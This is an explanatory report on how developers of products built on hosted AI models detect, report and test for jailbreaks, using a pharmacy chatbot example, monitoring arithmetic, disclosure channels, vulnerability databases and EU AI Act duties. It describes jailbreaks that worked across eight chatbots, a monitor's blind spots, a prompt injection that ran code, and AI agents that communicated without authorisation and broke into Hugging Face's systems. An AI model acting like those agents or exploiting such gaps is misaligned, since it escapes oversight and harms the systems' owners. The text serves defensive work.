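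Zhang and colleagues wrote a position paper with no experiments, so it doesn't show how many attacks these records would catch. Their full scheme covers 14 kinds of threat, which is probably more than a pharmacy chain could review. They acknowledge that thorough logging isn't feasible when outsiders can't see inside a closed system, and they call on cloud companies to provide more access.

Official guidance doesn't yet fill this gap. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out problems and open questions. It draws on a literature review and three workshops with practitioners, who repeatedly asked for guidance on monitoring methods. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring Deployed AI Systems* lists gaps in standards, data sharing and visibility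 into infrastructure. Limited visibility into infrastructure is also the chain's problem with a hosted model.

### False alarms and dangerous answers that nobody notices

Suppose the assistant has 200,000 conversations a month and gives a dangerous dose in 50 of them. An automated monitor with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity would flag 40 of those 50. It would also flag 2% of the 199,950 safe conversations, or 3,999. A pharmacist would have to read about 100 flagged conversations to find each dangerous one.

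Zhang and colleagues suggest checking everything with fast, simple rules and using a language model only for risky or unclear cases. The chain's first rule could select answers that contain a dose. If 10,000 conversations a month contain such an answer, including all 50 dangerous ones, running the same monitor on only those would raise about 199 false alarms instead of 3,999. But this rule would miss an answer such as "yes, that should be fine" to a customer who had named the dose in her question, so it has to be applied to questions as well.

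The ten dangerous answers that the monitor missed are harder to find because they are among almost 196,000 conversations it didn't flag. A random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 5% chance of including any of them. Complaints won't reliably reveal them either, because a customer who trusts the answer has no reason to complain.

Testing the monitor itself is more efficient. The chain can add 50 known dangerous answers from its earlier tests to the monitor's queue, without showing them to any customer. If the monitor flags all 50, it probably misses less than about 6% of similar answers. It may still miss many more of the kinds nobody has seen, so a pharmacist should also read some unflagged conversations about high-risk medicines.

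People can also see a warning and fail to act on it. Lu and Bengio describe how OpenAI staff noticed unauthorised communication between AI agents in May 2026 but didn't recognise its significance. A broader investigation began only on 19 July, after agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The chain should name one person who must follow up every alarm and can switch off dose answers without asking anyone else.

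Monitoring also creates a privacy risk, because the pharmacy's logs would contain customers' illnesses, medicines and questions about their children. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a travel assistant that books a flight correctly while its logging software stores the customer's full card details where staff can see them. They recommend recording who opens the logs and measuring what share of sensitive fields the software masks before storing them.

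The pharmacy can't mask everything, because a pharmacist needs the medicine, the dose and often the patient's age to judge an answer. It can remove names, addresses and order numbers, and delete most conversations after a short period, keeping only the counts from them. When it turns a real conversation into a test case, it should rewrite the case with an invented customer.

### A schedule for the pharmacy's assistant

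The chain could combine these checks as follows. The intervals are suggestions, and a product that can do more harm would need shorter ones.

| When | What the chain checks | What it does if something is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour | Replies to a few neutral prompts, compared with saved ones | Runs the daily cases immediately |
| Every day | 20 exploit cases and ten harmless twins at each entry point, from test accounts | Refers dose questions to a pharmacist until someone has read the answers |
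| Every day | Real conversations that the monitor flagged | Contacts the customer if an answer was dangerous, and turns it into a new case |
| Every week | The live configuration against the test copy, the fallback model, and each region and account type | Corrects the difference and reruns the affected cases |
| Every month | All 200 cases and their twins in the private copy, and the monitor's response to known dangerous answers | Repairs the assistant or the monitor before the next release |
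| Every three months | New held-out variants, and a practice run of the return to the previous version | Starts work on a new patch, or repairs the way back |
| Before the chain makes a change | The cases that the change could affect, followed by a release to 5% of customers | Keeps the previous version |
| When the host announces a shutdown | The whole paired test on the successor | Delays the move or chooses another model |

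The test cases should change every day, and all of them should be ones the assistant normally stops. If the exploit starts working again in 10% of attempts at one entry point, 20 attempts a day there have an 88% chance of showing it on the first day. If it works in only 1% of attempts, the chance is 18% on the first day and 76% within a week. Customers could receive dangerous answers in the meantime, so the daily cases don't replace the output filter or the monitor.

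When the hourly check shows a change but every exploit case still fails, the chain should run the full paired test before it saves the new replies as its baseline. It should also keep the original baseline. If it compared each day only with the day before, small changes could add up to a very different model without setting off an alarm.

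## Who tells developers about a new exploit, and who must check the product?

A developer that builds on someone else's model often has to find out about new exploits on its own. Model makers receive many of the reports, but usually no rule clearly requires them to tell every developer whose product might have the exploit. The developer also has to check the product, because nobody else can test all its layers together.

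### The route of a report

Suppose a researcher finds the dosage exploit while using the host's own chatbot. The pharmacy chain will hear about it only if the researcher reports it, the host accepts the report, and somebody then tells the host's customers.

Many reports never get past the first step. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 channels for reporting AI flaws, run by model makers, security organisations and public databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Some people post jailbreaks on social media instead, where attackers can read them as soon as the model's maker can.

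A researcher can also send a report to the wrong place. Google's reporting programme for security flaws lists four kinds of prompt attack but accepts reports of only three, and it directs reports about forbidden content to other channels. A researcher with evidence of a dangerous dose might therefore have to start again on a different form. The forms range from seven fields, on one of OpenAI's, to 53, at MITRE ATLAS, a collection of attacks on AI systems. Most have fields for little more than the model's name, but makers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need the version, the location and how the person reached the model, such as through a website, the API or another company's product.

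After a maker accepts a report, it may fix its own service without telling anyone. The pharmacy chain might notice only that its assistant had started to refuse more questions. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that makers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when their competitors' models could have the same weakness. A researcher who wants every maker to know has to contact each one.

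Longpre and colleagues built a system, also called FLARE-AI, to remove some of this work. The finder fills in one form with six required fields and selects from dozens of makers, agencies and databases. The software can then send the report to each of them, which should make it easier to reach several makers at once. But a product's developer most needs help with flaws that spread through fine-tuning and APIs, and the researchers leave those to future work. They also haven't yet measured whether the system produces more reports or faster repairs.

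### What developers could learn from one public warning

In April 2025, reports of two jailbreaks reached several AI developers and then the public. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps companies handle reports of software flaws, described the jailbreaks in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (note VU#667211, 2025).

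The note lists eight services on which the first exploit worked: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's chatbot. The second worked on all of these except Meta AI. Almost the same wording worked on each affected service, which CERT/CC took as a sign of a weakness common to many AI systems. CERT/CC informed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral on 6 March, 50 days before publication. It informed Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April.

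The note is unclear about what the companies did. According to its main text, affected vendors provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. But the table of responses contains only one statement, from DeepSeek, and lists the status of the other six companies as "Unknown". Microsoft, which makes Copilot, isn't in the table. Some companies may have replied to CERT/CC but not wanted their replies published.

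The table marks DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first exploit, although the main text lists its service among those affected. In its statement, DeepSeek denied that the exploit had leaked internal information and called it a traditional jailbreak, not a vulnerability in the system's architecture. It also promised to keep improving the model's protection. DeepSeek seems to have disagreed about what counts as a vulnerability, and a developer who read only the table could wrongly conclude that the exploit had failed.

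A developer with a product on one of these companies' models would have found the following answers:

| What the developer needs to know | What the note provides |
|---|---|
| Which services have the weakness? | Eight for the first exploit, seven for the second |
| Which versions of the models? | No versions |
| Does the exploit work through the API? | No information |
| Has the maker repaired it, and in which layer? | A general statement that vendors altered their services |
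| How serious is it? | Low severity on its own, but more dangerous in the hands of a motivated attacker |
| Which products built on the models have it? | No list of such products |

The note was still useful because it described both methods well enough for a developer to write test cases. Copilot's place on the list was also a warning to other developers. Copilot ran on OpenAI's models at the time, so the same exploits worked on ChatGPT and on another company's product built on the same family of models.

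The repaired layer matters because a fix to a chatbot may not reach the API. In January 2025, CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability* (2025) described a jailbreak that CERT/CC had reported to OpenAI 45 days before. When CERT/CC tried it, ChatGPT removed the prompt for violating its usage policies and then answered it anyway. CERT/CC reported that OpenAI had since mitigated the problem, but did not say how. Retraining the model might have helped products that used the new version, while improving the software that removes prompts in ChatGPT might not have helped them at all.

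### Component lists and numbered flaws

Developers of ordinary software have a better way to find out about new flaws. They can keep a list of every component in a product, with its version, often called a software bill of materials. When somebody finds a flaw in a component, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme can give the flaw an identifying number. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* describes the rest of the system, including standard severity scores and a national database. A program can check the component list against the database every day, so a developer can discover a flaw even if nobody sends a warning.

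VU#667211 would have been of little use to such a program because CERT/CC's machine-readable copy of the note contains no CVE numbers or severity scores.

Part of the problem is that the CVE programme defines a vulnerability as a weakness that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. This covers a planted instruction that makes an assistant leak customers' records, but not one that makes it recommend a dangerous dose, which harms a person while the software keeps running and no data leaks. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and publishes models, argues that a model's susceptibility to attack isn't a vulnerability under the CVE definition and that developers must deal with it when they design the application. NVIDIA has an interest in this view because it leaves the work to NVIDIA's customers.

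Even if an exploit had a CVE number, an AI developer would learn less from a match than an ordinary software developer does. A hosted model can change while its name stays the same, a jailbreak may work in only some attempts, and the product's own layers may stop it. For the pharmacy chain, a match would be a reason to run the paired test, but it wouldn't show that the assistant had the exploit.

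Some AI flaws are already in the CVE list. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) sorted entries from 2021 to 2025 into flaws unrelated to AI, flaws in the AI supply chain and attacks on the AI itself. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) called for a separate, global database of AI vulnerabilities. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit, has since rebuilt its AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) to focus on general-purpose AI.

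AVID now covers published weights, hosted models, developers' tools and finished applications. Majumdar writes in *What's New in AVID* that the relaunch added 277 reports, including CVE entries and results from automated red teaming. One report describes a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through an application called GPT Academic. The alliance plans a new release every week or two, and its software can import results from common testing tools.

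For now, AVID stores everything new as a "report" and adds nothing to its list of "vulnerabilities", because people in the field haven't agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. This leaves each developer to decide which reports matter. The pharmacy chain could search AVID for reports on its base model and on the software that connects the model to its leaflets. It would still have to know exactly what its assistant contains, because a report about a base model doesn't list the products built on it.

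Researchers have partly traced which published models were built from which others. But their records don't cover finished products, whose makers often don't say which model they use. The chain should therefore keep its own list of the model, filters, search software and any adapters, recording the version and supplier of each and who reads the notices about it.

### What developers do about safety

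Even good warnings help only if developers act on them. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, studied people who build software on models that others trained. They interviewed 18 developers for about an hour each, surveyed 86 more, and classified 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI.

The interviewees described these practices, among others:

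| Practice | Interviewees who mentioned it, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Testing the model's safety | 14 |
| Preparing a set of safety tests | 10 |
| Collecting users' feedback about safety | 9 |
| Relying on the model's maker to follow safe practices | 8 |
| Filtering what goes into or comes out of the model | 7 |
| Monitoring inputs and outputs after release | 7 |
| Studying information about the model's risks | 5 |

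Far more developers talked about testing a model than about studying its risks beforehand, which is when they would be most likely to find reports of known exploits, though some may do more than they mentioned. The quality of testing varied. Some combined automated scores with human checks, while one described picking a few questions at random to see whether the answers were safe.

The survey asked how often respondents did these things, on a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (as a critical priority). Collecting feedback about safety scored lowest, at 2.86, and 12.8% of respondents never did it. Respondents tested more often for bad behaviour by the model (3.22) than for misuse by its users (2.94), which includes jailbreaks. Malicious use played a part in 27.7% of the 874 publicised incidents, but these aren't a random sample of failures and didn't come from the respondents' own products.

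When Gao and colleagues asked what made safety work difficult, respondents agreed most strongly that they had too few people and that models were poorly documented (both scored 4.26 out of 5). One interviewee said that public benchmarks often didn't match a project's needs. These answers suggest that many developers wouldn't repeat a full paired test whenever somebody published a jailbreak, even if they knew they should.

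The study has limits. The researchers contacted 667 people through Hugging Face and interviewed 13 of them, along with five from their own network. Those who agreed may care more about safety than most. The survey relied on self-reports, and nearly half had only one or two years' experience with deep learning, the technique behind these models. Some participants worked on images or speech rather than language. Because the questions covered safety in general, the results can't show how many developers follow reports of new exploits.

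### What EU law requires of a model's maker

The European Union's AI Act gives some developers a right to information. Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that puts a model or system on the market under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the duties of providers of general-purpose models. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

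These providers must write documentation for companies that intend to build on the model, and keep it up to date. It must give those companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, though providers can still protect their trade secrets. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, such as the model's intended tasks, release date, licence, size, input formats and training data. Known exploits aren't on the list. A developer could argue that a serious exploit is a limitation that up-to-date documentation must mention, but the text doesn't clearly require a warning within any particular time.

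Makers of freely licensed models with published weights don't have to provide this documentation, unless the model counts as a systemic risk under the Act. Developers who download a smaller open model may therefore have no legal right to documentation, and they also have to build their own filters.

Fine-tuning can make a developer the provider of a new model, but rarely does. Guidelines the Commission published in July 2025 suggested a threshold of one third of the computing used to train the original. For the larger gpt-oss model, which took 2.1 million chip hours, that would be about 700,000 hours on the same chips. The pharmacy chain would use far less than this to train on a few thousand conversations. It would still be responsible for its assistant, because the Act treats models and finished AI systems separately.

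### Extra duties for high-risk systems

The Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Whether the pharmacy's assistant is high-risk depends on its purpose. An assistant that only explains leaflets may not qualify, but one that recommends doses to individual patients could count as a medical device and fall under the stricter rules.

The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways in which another company can become the provider of a high-risk system. It can put its name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modify one, or change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that turned a general chatbot into a tool for rejecting applicants would become a provider in the third way, even if it never changed the model's weights.

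A set of 2026 amendments called the Digital Omnibus now requires the original provider to give the new provider technical documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". Known exploits fit that last category much better than they fit anything in Annex XII. But the original provider does not have these duties if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

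A company that builds a high-risk system directly on a model from an API is the system's provider from the start, and it must have a written agreement with the model's supplier about the information, technical access and help it needs. Free and open-source components are exempt from this requirement, but general-purpose models are not. The agreement would be a good place for a promise to report new exploits within a fixed number of days. The law leaves the details to the two companies, and the Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts.

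CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that real products can involve more parties than these rules foresee. Different companies may host the model, fine-tune it and make the filter, and each could know about a different part of the same exploit.

### Dates and monitoring

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed most duties for high-risk systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* adds that systems built into products have until 2 August 2028. Article 25 is in the same chapter as these duties, so its rules on sharing information will probably apply from the same dates.

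Providers of high-risk systems will also have to monitor them after release. The Act's original wording, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 72* (2024), requires a provider to systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use, and to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that under the Omnibus providers still need a monitoring system and a written plan, but that the Commission will publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027 instead of imposing a binding one.

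Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* reports that monitoring and the reporting of serious incidents became compulsory on 2 August 2026 for high-risk systems connected with certain regulated products, so not all the monitoring duties moved to 2027 or 2028. Providers of those systems might have to monitor compliance before most of the requirements apply. A company with a high-risk system needs to confirm the date for its category.

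For one kind of harm, the Omnibus comes close to requiring companies to respond to known exploits. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the ban covers both systems intended for this purpose and systems that foreseeably and reproducibly make such images and lack adequate safeguards. Those safeguards have to correct misuse that the company has observed or others have reported. A company whose product was in Grok's position in January 2026 would have to show that its safeguards reliably prevent such images, so restricting a single entry point would hardly be enough.

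### What the host's contract leaves to the developer

Contracts generally make the developer responsible for the finished application. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms made customers responsible for judging whether the model's output suited their use, including whether a person should review it first. Microsoft's shared responsibility model divides the work similarly. The chain should read the current terms for its own account, which it has to do anyway to check the host's rules on test prompts.

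These terms settle who is responsible between the host and the chain. They don't bind a customer who takes a dangerous dose or override the duties in the AI Act. They also do little to help the chain learn about exploits. A large buyer, though probably not a small developer on standard terms, might be able to negotiate a clause that requires the host to report a new exploit, the versions it affects and the layer in which the host repaired it.

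### One repair for everyone, or a check of each product

The best argument for making model makers responsible is that a maker can protect thousands of products at once by repairing a hosted model, while a repair by the pharmacy chain protects only its own customers. Makers also have more specialists and can examine the model's internal workings. The developers in the study by Gao and colleagues lacked staff and documentation, so telling each of them to solve the same problem would waste effort and leave many products unprotected.

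This argument is weaker for published weights, because the maker can't update copies on other people's machines. Partnership on AI's list of safety measures from a 2024 workshop therefore includes a suggestion that makers of open models should meet a higher standard when they test for abuse before release. The list gives model makers the main responsibility for safety tests and application developers a supporting role.

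Makers can't replace what developers know about their own products. The host doesn't know which leaflets the assistant retrieves, which customers ask about children, or that the chain wants a pharmacist to answer certain questions. It might reasonably allow its model to discuss high doses with doctors, and a ban strict enough for the pharmacy's customers could make the model useless in a hospital. The custom GPTs that wrote essays on request showed the same mismatch on a smaller scale.

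NVIDIA supports its view by comparing the problem to SQL injection, where the fault lies in the application rather than the database. The comparison is only partly fair, because jailbreaks, unlike SQL injection, have no complete fix. If model makers left all jailbreaks to developers, they would make developers responsible for a weakness that developers could block but not remove.

The two sides are partly arguing about different jobs. The maker can best repair the model and warn its customers, while the developer can best find out whether the product is safe. Partnership on AI warns that responsibility can fall "through the cracks" when so many companies are involved, which can easily happen if each assumes the other has done both jobs.

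If the host announces that it has repaired the dosage exploit, the chain still has to rerun its 200 cases and their harmless counterparts, because the repair may cover only the host's chatbot or may fail once the assistant adds its leaflets. If the chain discovers the exploit first, it should send the host the cases, the model version and how it accessed the model. It should do this even if its own filter already stops the cases, because other products on the same model may have no such filter.
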